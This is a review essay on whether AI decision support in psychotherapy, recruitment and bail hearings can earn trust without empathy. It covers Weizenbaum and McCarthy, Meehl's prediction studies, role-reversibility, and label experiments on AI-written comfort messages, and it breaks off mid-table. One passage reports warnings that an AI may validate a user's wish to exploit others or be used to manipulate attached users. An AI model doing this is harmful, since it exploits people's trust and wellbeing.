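# Empathy, trust and AI decision support in psychotherapy, recruitment and the courts

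## The three kinds of decision, and what empathy, trust and support mean

AI decision support means using an AI system's output to inform a decision that a human has the authority to make and can make differently. Clinics, employers and courts use it, often for decisions that change the course of someone's life. Many people think that a patient, a job applicant or a defendant can trust only a decision-maker capable of empathy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised a similar worry in the 1970s about computer judges and therapists. Supporters of decision support tend to present it as a compromise in which the AI advises and a human still decides. Whether this answers the worry depends a good deal on what "empathy", "trust" and "support" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

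### Three decisions

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about depression. She could have cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches techniques for changing habits of thought and behaviour, a therapy that relies more on the relationship with the therapist, or a guided online course. A clinician proposes one of these, and she agrees or refuses. The choice mainly affects her own health, but it also affects patients waiting for treatment, because therapists' time is scarce. Software now collects information about symptoms before the first appointment and suggests to the clinician what the problem may be. Between sessions, chatbots can guide her through exercises.

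Suppose two hundred people apply for one office job. A recruiter cuts the list, and a manager interviews a handful and picks one. The applicants could gain or lose a livelihood, and the employer bears the consequences of the choice. AI systems rank applications and score tests, and some now conduct the first interview by voice and give the recruiter a transcript.

In the third case, police have arrested a man for burglary and a judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home or in jail. No court has convicted him. He may lose his job or his flat if he is jailed, but if he is released he may miss his court date or commit a crime, so the decision also affects the alleged victim and the public. In many American courts the judge sees a risk score, a number that a program computes from the defendant's record to predict an outcome such as missing a court date.

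Some discussions of AI call this last field "jurisdiction", meaning adjudication (deciding a legal dispute or criminal case), not the territory a court covers. A ruling on release does not determine guilt, but it is one of the decisions a judge makes during a criminal case.

A clinician's job is to help the patient. A recruiter works for the employer and has no duty to look after the applicant. A judge has to treat the defendant fairly without taking the defendant's side. An account of trust that works for psychotherapy may therefore work poorly for the courts.

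### Empathy

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Perry, 2024) divides empathy into cognitive, emotional and motivational parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. Emotional empathy is sharing that feeling to some degree while knowing that it belongs to the other person. Motivational empathy, also called empathic concern or compassion, is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help.

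Understanding someone and wanting to help them often occur separately. A skilled con man understands his victim very well but does not wish him well, and a friend may badly want to help without knowing what is wrong.

They can also occur separately in software. Suppose a patient cancels a therapy session for the third time, saying that it has been another busy week and everything is fine. A language model with access to the earlier messages could infer that everything is probably not fine, that the patient may be ashamed of having skipped the exercises, and that one more missed week will likely lead to dropping out. It could then draft a reply that makes it easy to come back. This is cognitive empathy, at least in performance, and a therapist might learn something from the draft. But the system can do all of this without feeling the patient's shame or caring whether the patient returns.

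Perry expects AI to do well at recognising emotional states but argues that, at least as it was in 2024, it lacked the other two capacities. Part of the argument is that people have limited time and emotional energy, so spending some of it on someone signals that the person matters. A language model's reply takes almost no effort to produce, and the next user will get one just as warm.

Researchers can test the claim about cognitive empathy by checking whether a system reads people correctly. The claims about feeling and caring are harder to check, because even a moving message doesn't show whether its sender feels anything. Perry's case therefore rests on a view of what kind of thing a language model is. "Wanting to help" is also ambiguous. A developer could train a system to pursue a patient's welfare, and it might do so more steadily than a tired therapist. If caring means reliably acting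 to help, such a system cares to some degree. Perry's definition includes feelings of concern, so steady helpful behaviour is not enough to meet it.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were counting only on his routine. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and can also trust the shopkeeper to want customers to be safe. Trust can be betrayed because someone who trusts gives another person an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they won't take it.

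Baier also thought that one person trusts another with some particular thing. The patient trusts the therapist with secrets and with part of her health, and the defendant has to entrust his liberty to the judge. The trusted person normally has some discretion, within limits, over how to look after that thing. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if he meant well. This discretion matters for decision support because a judge who had to follow a formula in every case would have none, and it is unclear what a defendant would then be trusting the judge to do.

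Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to count on it to perform as expected, without attributing good will to it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats reliance as behaviour, meaning what a person does after handing over a task, and allows that a person may rely on something with little or no trust in it. A judge who follows a risk score in ninety cases out of a hundred therefore relies on it, but that count does not show whether the judge trusts it.

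Much of the research on trust in AI borrows a model from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Predictability alone does not meet the definition. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. Their model gives three grounds on which one person finds another trustworthy:

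- **Ability**: the skills that count in the domain in question. An excellent analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- **Benevolence**: the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague with no duty to do so and no reward.
- **Integrity**: keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not sufficient, since a person can be consistently selfish.

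Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently, and too little of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others before knowing anything about them.

Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from other people, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through dealing with the person. They were writing about colleagues in organisations, so applying this elsewhere is a guess, though it seems reasonable. A patient may see the same therapist every week for months, while a defendant may stand before the judge for a few minutes and an applicant may never meet the person who turned them down. If the proposal holds in these settings, benevolence should matter more in therapy, and integrity more in hiring and the courts.

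The two accounts differ on how far trust depends on good will. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will towards oneself, even if it is minimal, so a judge who is scrupulously fair but indifferent to the defendant would seem to earn only reliance. In the management model, integrity can be part of the basis for trust. Other philosophers have also doubted the good-will condition, since people trust colleagues to do a job well without wondering how the colleagues feel about them. A definition that covers all three fields has to allow either good will or fairness as a basis for trust. Trust is therefore accepting vulnerability to another party in the belief that it is able and willing to act in one's interest or by fair standards. On that definition, someone who says that a judge without empathy cannot earn trust still has to explain why fairness would not be enough.

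*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports the position that people cannot trust technology in this sense and can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. The same paper gives the reply that people rely on the technology and also trust the company that supplies it. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) holds that benevolence and honesty matter less as grounds for trusting AI, because AI systems lack intentions, so trust depends mostly on perceived ability. A defendant with a risk score therefore has several parties to trust or distrust, among them the judge, the court that bought the program and the firm that wrote it.

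Trust is an attitude that can be misplaced, whereas being trustworthy means deserving trust. Afroogh and colleagues describe mismatches between the two in both directions. Doctors may distrust a program that predicts heart disease accurately because they cannot follow its reasoning, or trust one that predicts badly because it has a handsome interface. The same mismatches occur with people, as when a job candidate's charm wins more trust than the candidate deserves. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the trusted party deserves. A survey of patients can establish how much they trust a service, but someone still has to assess the quality of the service separately.

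### From support to replacement

People use the phrase "using AI in hiring" for several arrangements between an AI that fetches facts for a recruiter and an AI that hires on its own. Five steps cover most of them.

| Step | Example from hiring | Where the human stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies information | Software summarises each application | In the loop: a recruiter decides, with no suggestion to accept or reject |
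| AI recommends | Software proposes a shortlist | In the loop: a recruiter accepts or changes it |
| AI decides routine cases and passes on the rest | Software rejects applicants who lack a required licence and sends unclear cases to a recruiter | In the loop for the unclear cases only |
| AI decides subject to review | Software sorts all applicants and a recruiter checks the results | In the loop if the recruiter checks every result before the letters go out; on the loop if the recruiter only monitors |
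| AI decides alone | Software sends the letters | Out of the loop |

Decision support covers the top two rows, provided the human really can decide otherwise. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, and an organisation can grant the authority to override while making it hard to use. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes a case from Poland, where public job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, which in effect left the decision to the algorithm.

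The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that humans formally make under the strong influence of a system's recommendations. This can happen without managers causing it, because a person may go along with the machine even when other information shows it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2017, the police in Durham, England, adopted a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and left officers to choose between custody and rehabilitation. By that description, the tool belongs in the second row, but we would need to know how officers used it to be sure.

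Even in the top row, the software influences the decision, because summarising an application involves selecting what is relevant. A recruiter who reads only the summary will not notice what it leaves out. In the middle row, a lot depends on who defines "routine". The European Union paper gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a human when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared. The paper warns against assuming that the system will recognise such a case as unusual, and if it does not, the case never reaches a human.

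"Human in the loop", the phrase most often used in promises about AI decision support, strictly means that a human reviews or makes each individual decision before it takes effect. The European guidelines whose wording *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats define it more loosely, as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and add that this is often neither possible nor desirable. A capability that nobody uses would meet the guidelines' definition but not the strict one. A human *on* the loop supervises the system and, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), steps in only when necessary.

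Human-in-command means that people control the system as a whole, including whether and when to use it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists it first in an ordering by decreasing human involvement, ahead of human-in-the-loop. That ordering makes sense for an institution but could be the wrong way round for a defendant, because the officials who chose the system, set its thresholds and can switch it off are in command even if it decides every case alone and nobody looks at the defendant's. Human-in-command is therefore compatible with all five rows of the table and has no row of its own.

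Some researchers reject a single scale. Shneiderman (2020) traces it to a list of ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy, that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. He argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions that can both be high. A hiring program might read ten thousand applications overnight and still let the recruiter see its criteria, change their weights, rerun the ranking and retrieve any application. It would automate far more than a program that writes summaries, and arguably give the recruiter more control over the result. Shneiderman also expects such designs to improve human performance greatly, which is a stronger claim than that they keep a human in charge. The five steps classify arrangements by who decides the individual case and don't measure performance.

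## The argument that these decisions need an empathetic human

### Weizenbaum's objection and McCarthy's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum's worry about computer judges and therapists grew out of ELIZA, a program he had written that held typed conversations in English. He described it in print in 1966, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. The program found the highest-ranked keyword in each sentence and used a rule attached to it to turn the user's words into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint about everybody could produce a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that he chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in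 which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

People who tried ELIZA quickly became emotionally involved with it, which startled Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him build the program but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan shared their hope. Weizenbaum had wanted to study why people believe what a computer prints. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes him explaining that important decisions "increasingly tend to be made in response to computer output". So he was thinking about computers that inform human decisions as well as computers that decide alone.

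In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that nobody should give computers decisions that call for compassion and wisdom. He set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and could even get some right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

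He argued that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would lapse if someone built a wise computer. But he also thought that a computer's intelligence would always remain alien to some range of human affairs, because a computer does not learn about the world as a child does, by growing up among people. In 1972 he had also complained that no human is responsible any longer for a machine's output, which leaves someone who disagrees with it nothing to argue against. Decision support partly addresses this complaint, because a named person signs the decision. It helps less if that person cannot explain why the machine recommended it.

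John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed with nearly all of this. Weizenbaum's book quotes him asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and gives his answer as "nothing". In his review of the book, McCarthy stood by the remark but wanted "tell" changed to "eventually tell". The two men exchanged replies by email in April 1976. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered the claim that a computer's different experience would keep it from understanding humans by pointing to people who are deaf and blind but still come to understand the world much as others do. The example shows that a person can manage without two senses, but such a person still has a body that feels pain and a family that brought them up, which is the kind of experience Weizenbaum was talking about.

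Their exchange about therapy is more useful. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked at what price. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would cost the whole culture dearly. McCarthy answered that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He then asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side effects. (He thought such work premature in 1976 and had no program to recommend.)

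In McCarthy's terms, damage to a patient's self-image is a side effect that researchers could look for with a questionnaire during a trial. That seems right for individual patients, but a trial would not detect a slow change in how a society thinks about people. Weizenbaum's fear for the culture is therefore harder to dismiss, although he offered it as a belief, not a finding.

### The argument in four premises

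Today people usually speak of empathy where Weizenbaum wrote of wisdom, and they seldom spell the argument out. It goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding well about a patient, an applicant or a defendant requires understanding the person's situation from within.
2. People can reasonably trust only a decider who cares about them or has something at stake.
3. AI lacks that capacity: it cannot understand people from within or care about them, and it has nothing at stake.
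4. A human in the loop supplies what AI lacks.

Therefore a human should make the decision, with AI at most advising.

Premise 1 concerns the quality of the decision and premise 2 concerns trust, so refuting only one of them still leaves a reason to want a human. The argument also depends on what "from within" means. If it means working out what someone thinks and feels, which is cognitive empathy, a language model may already do it, which would undermine premise 3. If it means sharing the feeling, premise 3 is much easier to defend, but it is harder to see why a good decision would require it.

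### Does a good decision need understanding from within?

Psychologists have compared human judgement with simple formulas for about seventy years, and the results cast doubt on premise 1. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them using weights from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as whether students would pass a course, prisoners would break parole or psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

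William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with human judgement again in 2000, using 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the humans were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Training and experience did not bring the humans up to the formulas' accuracy. Clinicians also did relatively worse when their information included an interview, where one would expect them to gain an understanding of the person from within.

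This is strong evidence about prediction, but the decisions also require judging what a prediction justifies. A researcher can look up later whether a defendant missed his court date, but not whether a one-in-five chance of missing it justified jailing him before trial, and no formula fitted to past cases can settle that second question.

The findings also leave room for empathy in collecting information, which Meehl separated from combining it. He objected to people doing the combining. A therapist who senses that a patient has lost hope can record that as a rating, and a formula can use the rating along with everything else. Meehl also gave a famous example of when a human should ignore the formula. If a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should disregard it. Similarly, a judge who asks a defendant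 why he missed his last hearing may learn that he was in hospital. But if people were good at recognising such exceptions, they should have beaten the formulas more often than they did.

The philosopher and psychiatrist Jodi Halpern gives probably the best reason to think that feeling, and not only understanding, improves decisions. She argues that a doctor's emotional response guides attention. A doctor who feels some of a patient's dread may ask a question that a detached colleague would not think of, and a patient who notices the response will tell the doctor more. This is plausible, but it mainly supports having an empathetic person hold the conversation. Someone else, or a formula, could still combine the information from it to reach a decision.

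Feeling can also make decisions worse. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that emotional empathy works like a spotlight, directing our concern to one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves, and away from everyone else. One of his examples is an experiment published in 1995 by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to make her remaining time more comfortable, and they could move her up the list ahead of children with stronger claims. About a third moved her up when told to stay objective, compared with about three quarters when told to imagine how she felt.

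Similar problems arise in psychotherapy and recruitment. A clinician who stretches the rules for one patient lengthens the wait for patients she has not met, and a recruiter may warm to an applicant who reminds him of his younger self. Bloom does not object to understanding other people, or to compassion guided by reasoning, so his case leaves a weaker version of premise 1 in place. Good decisions often depend on facts about someone's life that only come out when somebody asks and listens. This does not mean the decision-maker has to share the person's feelings, and when the task is to predict an outcome, the evidence favours using a formula.

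Another defence of human judgement in the courts is that a ruling is not a prediction. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) supposes that an AI system could accurately predict how a good human judge would decide a case. He objects that the prediction would still come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, whereas a valid judgment has to rest on reasons. This is close to Weizenbaum's complaint about unacceptable "bases", but it has little to do with empathy, because a cold judge could still give good legal reasons.

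### Is a fair institution enough?

Premise 2 is easy to attack because it contains the word "only". Universities often mark exams anonymously, and students trust the marks more because the marker does not know them. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. In both cases, people believe the standards are fair, so they accept being vulnerable to a decider who cannot care about them in particular. If trust can rest on either fair standards or good will, a judge or recruiter can earn it without affection.

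A defender of the premise could argue that having something at stake, such as a job or a reputation, keeps the marker honest, but institutions can create such incentives in other ways. A court could publish how often its risk scores are wrong, hold an official accountable for them, and give every defendant a quick appeal to someone who can reverse the result. This would also address Weizenbaum's worry about having nobody to argue with.

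Fair standards protect people less when the decider has a lot of discretion. No rule can require a judge to wonder whether there is more to a story, so an indifferent judge might follow every rule and still fail to ask an important question. The more the outcome depends on the decider's effort, the more reason people have to want a decider who cares about getting the decision right, though this is a weaker requirement than caring about the people themselves.

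People's idea of fairness also includes something that looks like empathy. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. He found that they judged an official's fairness partly by whether the official had listened to them and was trying to do right by them. People who thought they had been treated fairly were more willing to accept a result that went against them. So a fair institution may be enough, but people will probably not see it as fair if nobody in it appears to listen. A survey of what people do trust cannot settle premise 2, which is about what they can *reasonably* trust.

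### What does AI lack?

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather, writing with Halpern, defend premise 3 in its strongest form. San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021) reports their view that simulating empathy with AI in health care is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy. The two claims need separate support. A system with real emotions would refute the first. The second is about what we owe to people who are suffering, and on one reading it would hold even if patients felt better after talking to a machine.

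Bloom joined three colleagues, some of whom had disagreed with him about the value of empathy, to write a short paper on the other side. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), deliberately leave aside whether AI can be empathic. They ask how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They gave ChatGPT prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments and report four differences from humans:

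- It did not avoid expressing empathy for strangers.
- It did not tire.
- It expressed empathy equally for different groups.
- When asked to favour someone it had expressed empathy for, it declined and cited fairness.

These were informal tests of a chatbot from 2023, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. It is not surprising that a program doesn't get tired. The absence of favouritism is more interesting because favouritism is the problem in Batson's experiment.

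The same paper lists several dangers, including Perry's point about effort. People may get used to unlimited sympathy and find their friends disappointing, or the AI may validate a person's wish to exploit someone. Companies could also use people's attachment to the AI to manipulate them. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know they are dealing with a machine, and they treat how users then respond as an open question for experiments.

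Montemayor and his co-authors think it matters in itself whether empathy is real, while Inzlicht and his co-authors think an expression of empathy can do good even if there is no feeling behind it. So their disagreement is not really about whether AI has feelings. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) proposes that the requirements vary with the use. A system that helps with care tasks may only need to respond appropriately. But in psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, patients need to feel truly cared for, and some writers think they must sense that the carer has real feelings about what happens to them.

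Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, side with the critics in calling AI's empathy fake. Their main objection is that selling it "cheapens" real empathy by turning empathy into a product for calming customers or cutting the cost of staff who comfort people. They would rather use AI to train human empathy, for example by having a language model play a patient in an exercise for nurses. They think ordinary, undirected use of chatbots is extremely unlikely to train empathy.

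The legal scholar Eugene Volokh applies a position like that of Inzlicht and his colleagues to judges, and goes further. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports his view that being compassionate or merciful "is as it does", and that we should accept a computer judge if a panel of humans rates its opinions as highly as those of human judges. His test at least concerns decisions, whereas most of the evidence about AI and empathy concerns tone, and a warm tone in a rejection letter does not improve the applicant's chances. But a panel that reads only the finished opinion cannot tell what questions the judge failed to ask.

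The part of premise 3 about stakes is harder to dispute. A risk-score program cannot lose its job, reputation or liberty. The firm that sells it can lose money, and the officials who bought it can lose an election, but they may never look at the individual case.

### What does the human add?

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion still depends on premise 4, which says that putting a human in the loop puts empathy in the loop because humans are capable of empathy. But people don't always use that capacity. A recruiter with one afternoon to get through two hundred applications is still capable of empathy, but may not use it for any of the applicants.

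University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes chatbots' apparent superiority at empathy to health systems that leave doctors too little time and too much paperwork to show the empathy they have. Using AI for the paperwork could free doctors to pay attention to patients. But it could have the opposite effect if the AI holds the conversation and the human only signs the decision. The human would then have to rely on a transcript, which seems a poor basis for understanding someone from within.

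Premise 4 is therefore an empirical claim, and whether it is true could vary between clinics and courtrooms. To test it, we would need to know whether the human meets the person or only sees a file, how much time the human has, how often the human overrides the recommendation, and whether those overrides are good decisions. A judge who departs from a risk score in a third of cases is clearly exercising judgement, but if the departures correlate with the defendant's appearance, defendants would be better off without that judgement. If the purpose of involving a human is trust, we would also have to ask the people affected whether the human's presence makes a difference to them. Legislators who require a human decider tend to take much of this for granted.

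### How the argument changes between therapy, hiring and the courts

The argument is strongest in psychotherapy because empathy there is part of the treatment. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* notes that patients who feel cared for tend to have better outcomes. This is a correlation, and some patients may feel cared for because they are getting better, but most therapists would find it very strange to think that the relationship has no effect. Even so, treating a patient and choosing her treatment are separate jobs. Whether a woman with depression would do better with cognitive behavioural therapy or a guided online course is largely a question of prediction, and Meehl's results apply to it. An empathetic clinician still has to explain the options and find out which ones the patient would stick with.

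It is not clear that job applicants should want empathy at all, since hiring one applicant out of sympathy means turning down another. Cognitive empathy can help an applicant, as when a recruiter realises that a two-year gap on a CV was probably spent caring for a sick parent. But it can also help the recruiter sense how badly someone needs the job and offer them a lower salary. Applicants can reasonably ask for a fair hearing on relevant criteria rather than empathy, which makes premise 2 look weak in hiring.

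In 2009 Americans argued publicly about whether empathy is compatible with the impartiality judges owe to both sides. When Justice David Souter announced his retirement from the Supreme Court that May, President Barack Obama said he would look for a successor with empathy, by which he meant an understanding of people's hopes and struggles. He called it essential to just decisions. He nominated Sonia Sotomayor. At her confirmation hearings, the Republican senator Jeff Sessions objected that empathy for one party is always prejudice against another. Sotomayor declined to defend the president's standard and told the senators that judges apply the law and can't rely on what is in their hearts. The Senate confirmed her by 68 to 31.

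The legal scholar Susan Bandes replied to the critics that year in *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law*. She argued that they had confused empathy, the capacity to understand another person's perspective, with sympathy. Empathy does not determine who should win, and a judge can and should extend it to both parties. Judges cannot do their work without it, because they constantly have to assess what people intended, feared or could reasonably have known. In her view, the real danger is that judges empathise selectively. Understanding people like oneself takes so little effort that a judge may mistake it for neutrality.

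A case before the Supreme Court that same spring illustrates this. School officials in Arizona had strip-searched a thirteen-year-old girl, Savana Redding, because they suspected her of hiding ibuprofen tablets. During oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer compared the search to undressing for gym class. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the court, told a newspaper that her colleagues had never been a thirteen-year-old girl. The court had to decide whether the search was reasonable. That depended partly on how intrusive it was, and therefore on what it was like for someone of that age. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the search had violated Redding's constitutional rights.

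Bandes's defence answers Sessions, because understanding one side does not stop a judge from understanding the other. She also agrees with Bloom that we empathise most easily with people like ourselves. But her defence gives the four-premise argument only limited support. The empathy she defends is cognitive, and a language model could describe to a judge how a search like that feels to a girl of thirteen. Her defence therefore doesn't yet show that only a human can decide, though it might be a reason to give judges such a tool, particularly judges who would not have thought to ask.

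### Those who judge should be liable to judgement

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges on the basis of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. They call this role-reversibility. Their case relies on neither feelings nor accuracy. They expect machines to keep improving, so they do not want it to depend on the mistakes machines make today.

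Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it. They call this a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic. An AI system cannot go to prison, so they conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

This makes "something at stake" in premise 2 more precise. A judge usually has no personal stake in a particular defendant's case, and shouldn't have one, but is subject to the same law as the defendant. That shared exposure may mean little in practice. A judge with a good salary and a house in the suburbs is formally subject to the same burglary laws as a man who sleeps in his car, but is much less likely to need bail. Juries fit the ideal better than judges do because courts draw them from the wider population.

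The argument also has a drawback. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that it supports keeping some judgements human even if machines become demonstrably better by every measure of results. If an AI could jail a fifth fewer defendants with no increase in crime or missed hearings, keeping the human judge would mean jailing more people for the sake of democratic equality, which those people might not see as a benefit.

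Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a different objection. He accepts that role-reversibility matters while humans do the judging, but only because it serves further ends. He thinks a system of AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For instance, if the aim is to stop rulers from imposing burdens they would never bear, a legislature whose members are subject to the AI's rulings might achieve it. His objection depends on role-reversibility being valuable only as a safeguard, and not in itself.

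In their 2023 paper, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. This argument has some merit, because mercy seems to require someone who could have insisted on the full penalty and chose not to. A program that reduced every tenth sentence at random would be lenient, but it would be strange to call it merciful. Volokh would presumably answer that a prisoner released early does not much care whether the reduction counts as mercy. The appeal to mercy also brings back some of the concern for the defendant that the original argument did not rely on.

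Role-reversibility applies only partly to the other fields. Most recruiters have applied for jobs and will do so again, so they can change places with applicants more easily than judges can with defendants. The idea fits psychotherapy less well, because the therapist proposes a treatment that the patient can refuse, and neither judges the other. In the courts, the argument allows judges to take AI advice of any quality, as long as they make the decision themselves. A judge who approves whatever the risk score suggests would not be making the decision, even though that judge could one day be a defendant.

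## Experiments on empathetic messages written by AI or with its help

Inzlicht and his colleagues left it to experiments to show how people respond to an AI's expressions of empathy when they know the source. Psychologists have now run many of these experiments, which can show how much people's response to a message depends on who they think sent it. That matters in psychotherapy, where an AI can draft the words and a human can send them. Nearly all of the experiments use short messages of comfort or advice, and no participant stands to lose a job or go to jail, so they can't show whether an AI would make good decisions about treatment, hiring or bail.

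### The same reply from a person or a machine

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. The researchers looked for a label effect, a change in how people judge the same message when they believe an AI, rather than a human, wrote it. One of the researchers, Anat Perry, divides empathy into cognitive, emotional and motivational parts.

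In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some of them that an AI would reply, and the rest that another participant would. Everyone waited sixty seconds and then received a reply from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to show all three kinds of empathy. Each reply answered a different story, but the same model wrote them all, so any average difference between the two groups came from what they had been told about who would reply.

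People who thought a human had written the reply rated it as more empathetic than people who thought an AI had. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.34 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the ratings). A randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect was a little larger, at 0.43, on a measure of shared warmth, trust and feeling uplifted.

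In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project at Stanford, Zhao (2025) repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 272 usable participants, Zhao found that the AI label had an effect of 0.47 on empathy and 0.37 on warmth. The label lowered ratings, but participants in the AI group still rated the replies they received above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, less than one point below the other group.

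In later studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to stress understanding, shared feeling or care. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary of the research, explains that participants rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labelled human or AI. They found replies that stressed shared feeling or care more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. This makes sense, because "You must have felt humiliated when he said that in front of everyone" is a useful observation whoever makes it, but "my heart aches for you" is false if the sender has no feelings.

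The researchers also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, expecting a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who took the AI's reply mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some people were even willing to wait for a human who would only read their story and send nothing back. In an earlier version of the work, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, some participants were willing to wait up to two years for this. That is hard to take literally, since people's troubles usually change over two years, but it suggests that these participants wanted something other than a well-worded reply.

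The most important result for decision support comes from participants who believed that a human had written the reply. The more they suspected, without being prompted, that the human had used AI, the less empathy and support they found in the reply. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels, because the researchers did not assign the suspicions at random. Some participants may have suspected AI because they found the reply cold. Zhao found a trend in the same direction that was not statistically significant, though the sample was much smaller.

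### When the AI's advice wins under either label

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, reached a rather different conclusion. They used a hundred short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding. Each participant rated five texts on five-point scales. The researchers told one group that humans had written the advice, told another that an AI had, and told a third nothing about the author. The labels did not depend on who had written each text.

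The average ratings from the 641 participants in the first experiment, leaving out the group without a label, were as follows:

| What participants rated | Human text, "human" label | Human text, "AI" label | AI text, "human" label | AI text, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
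| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

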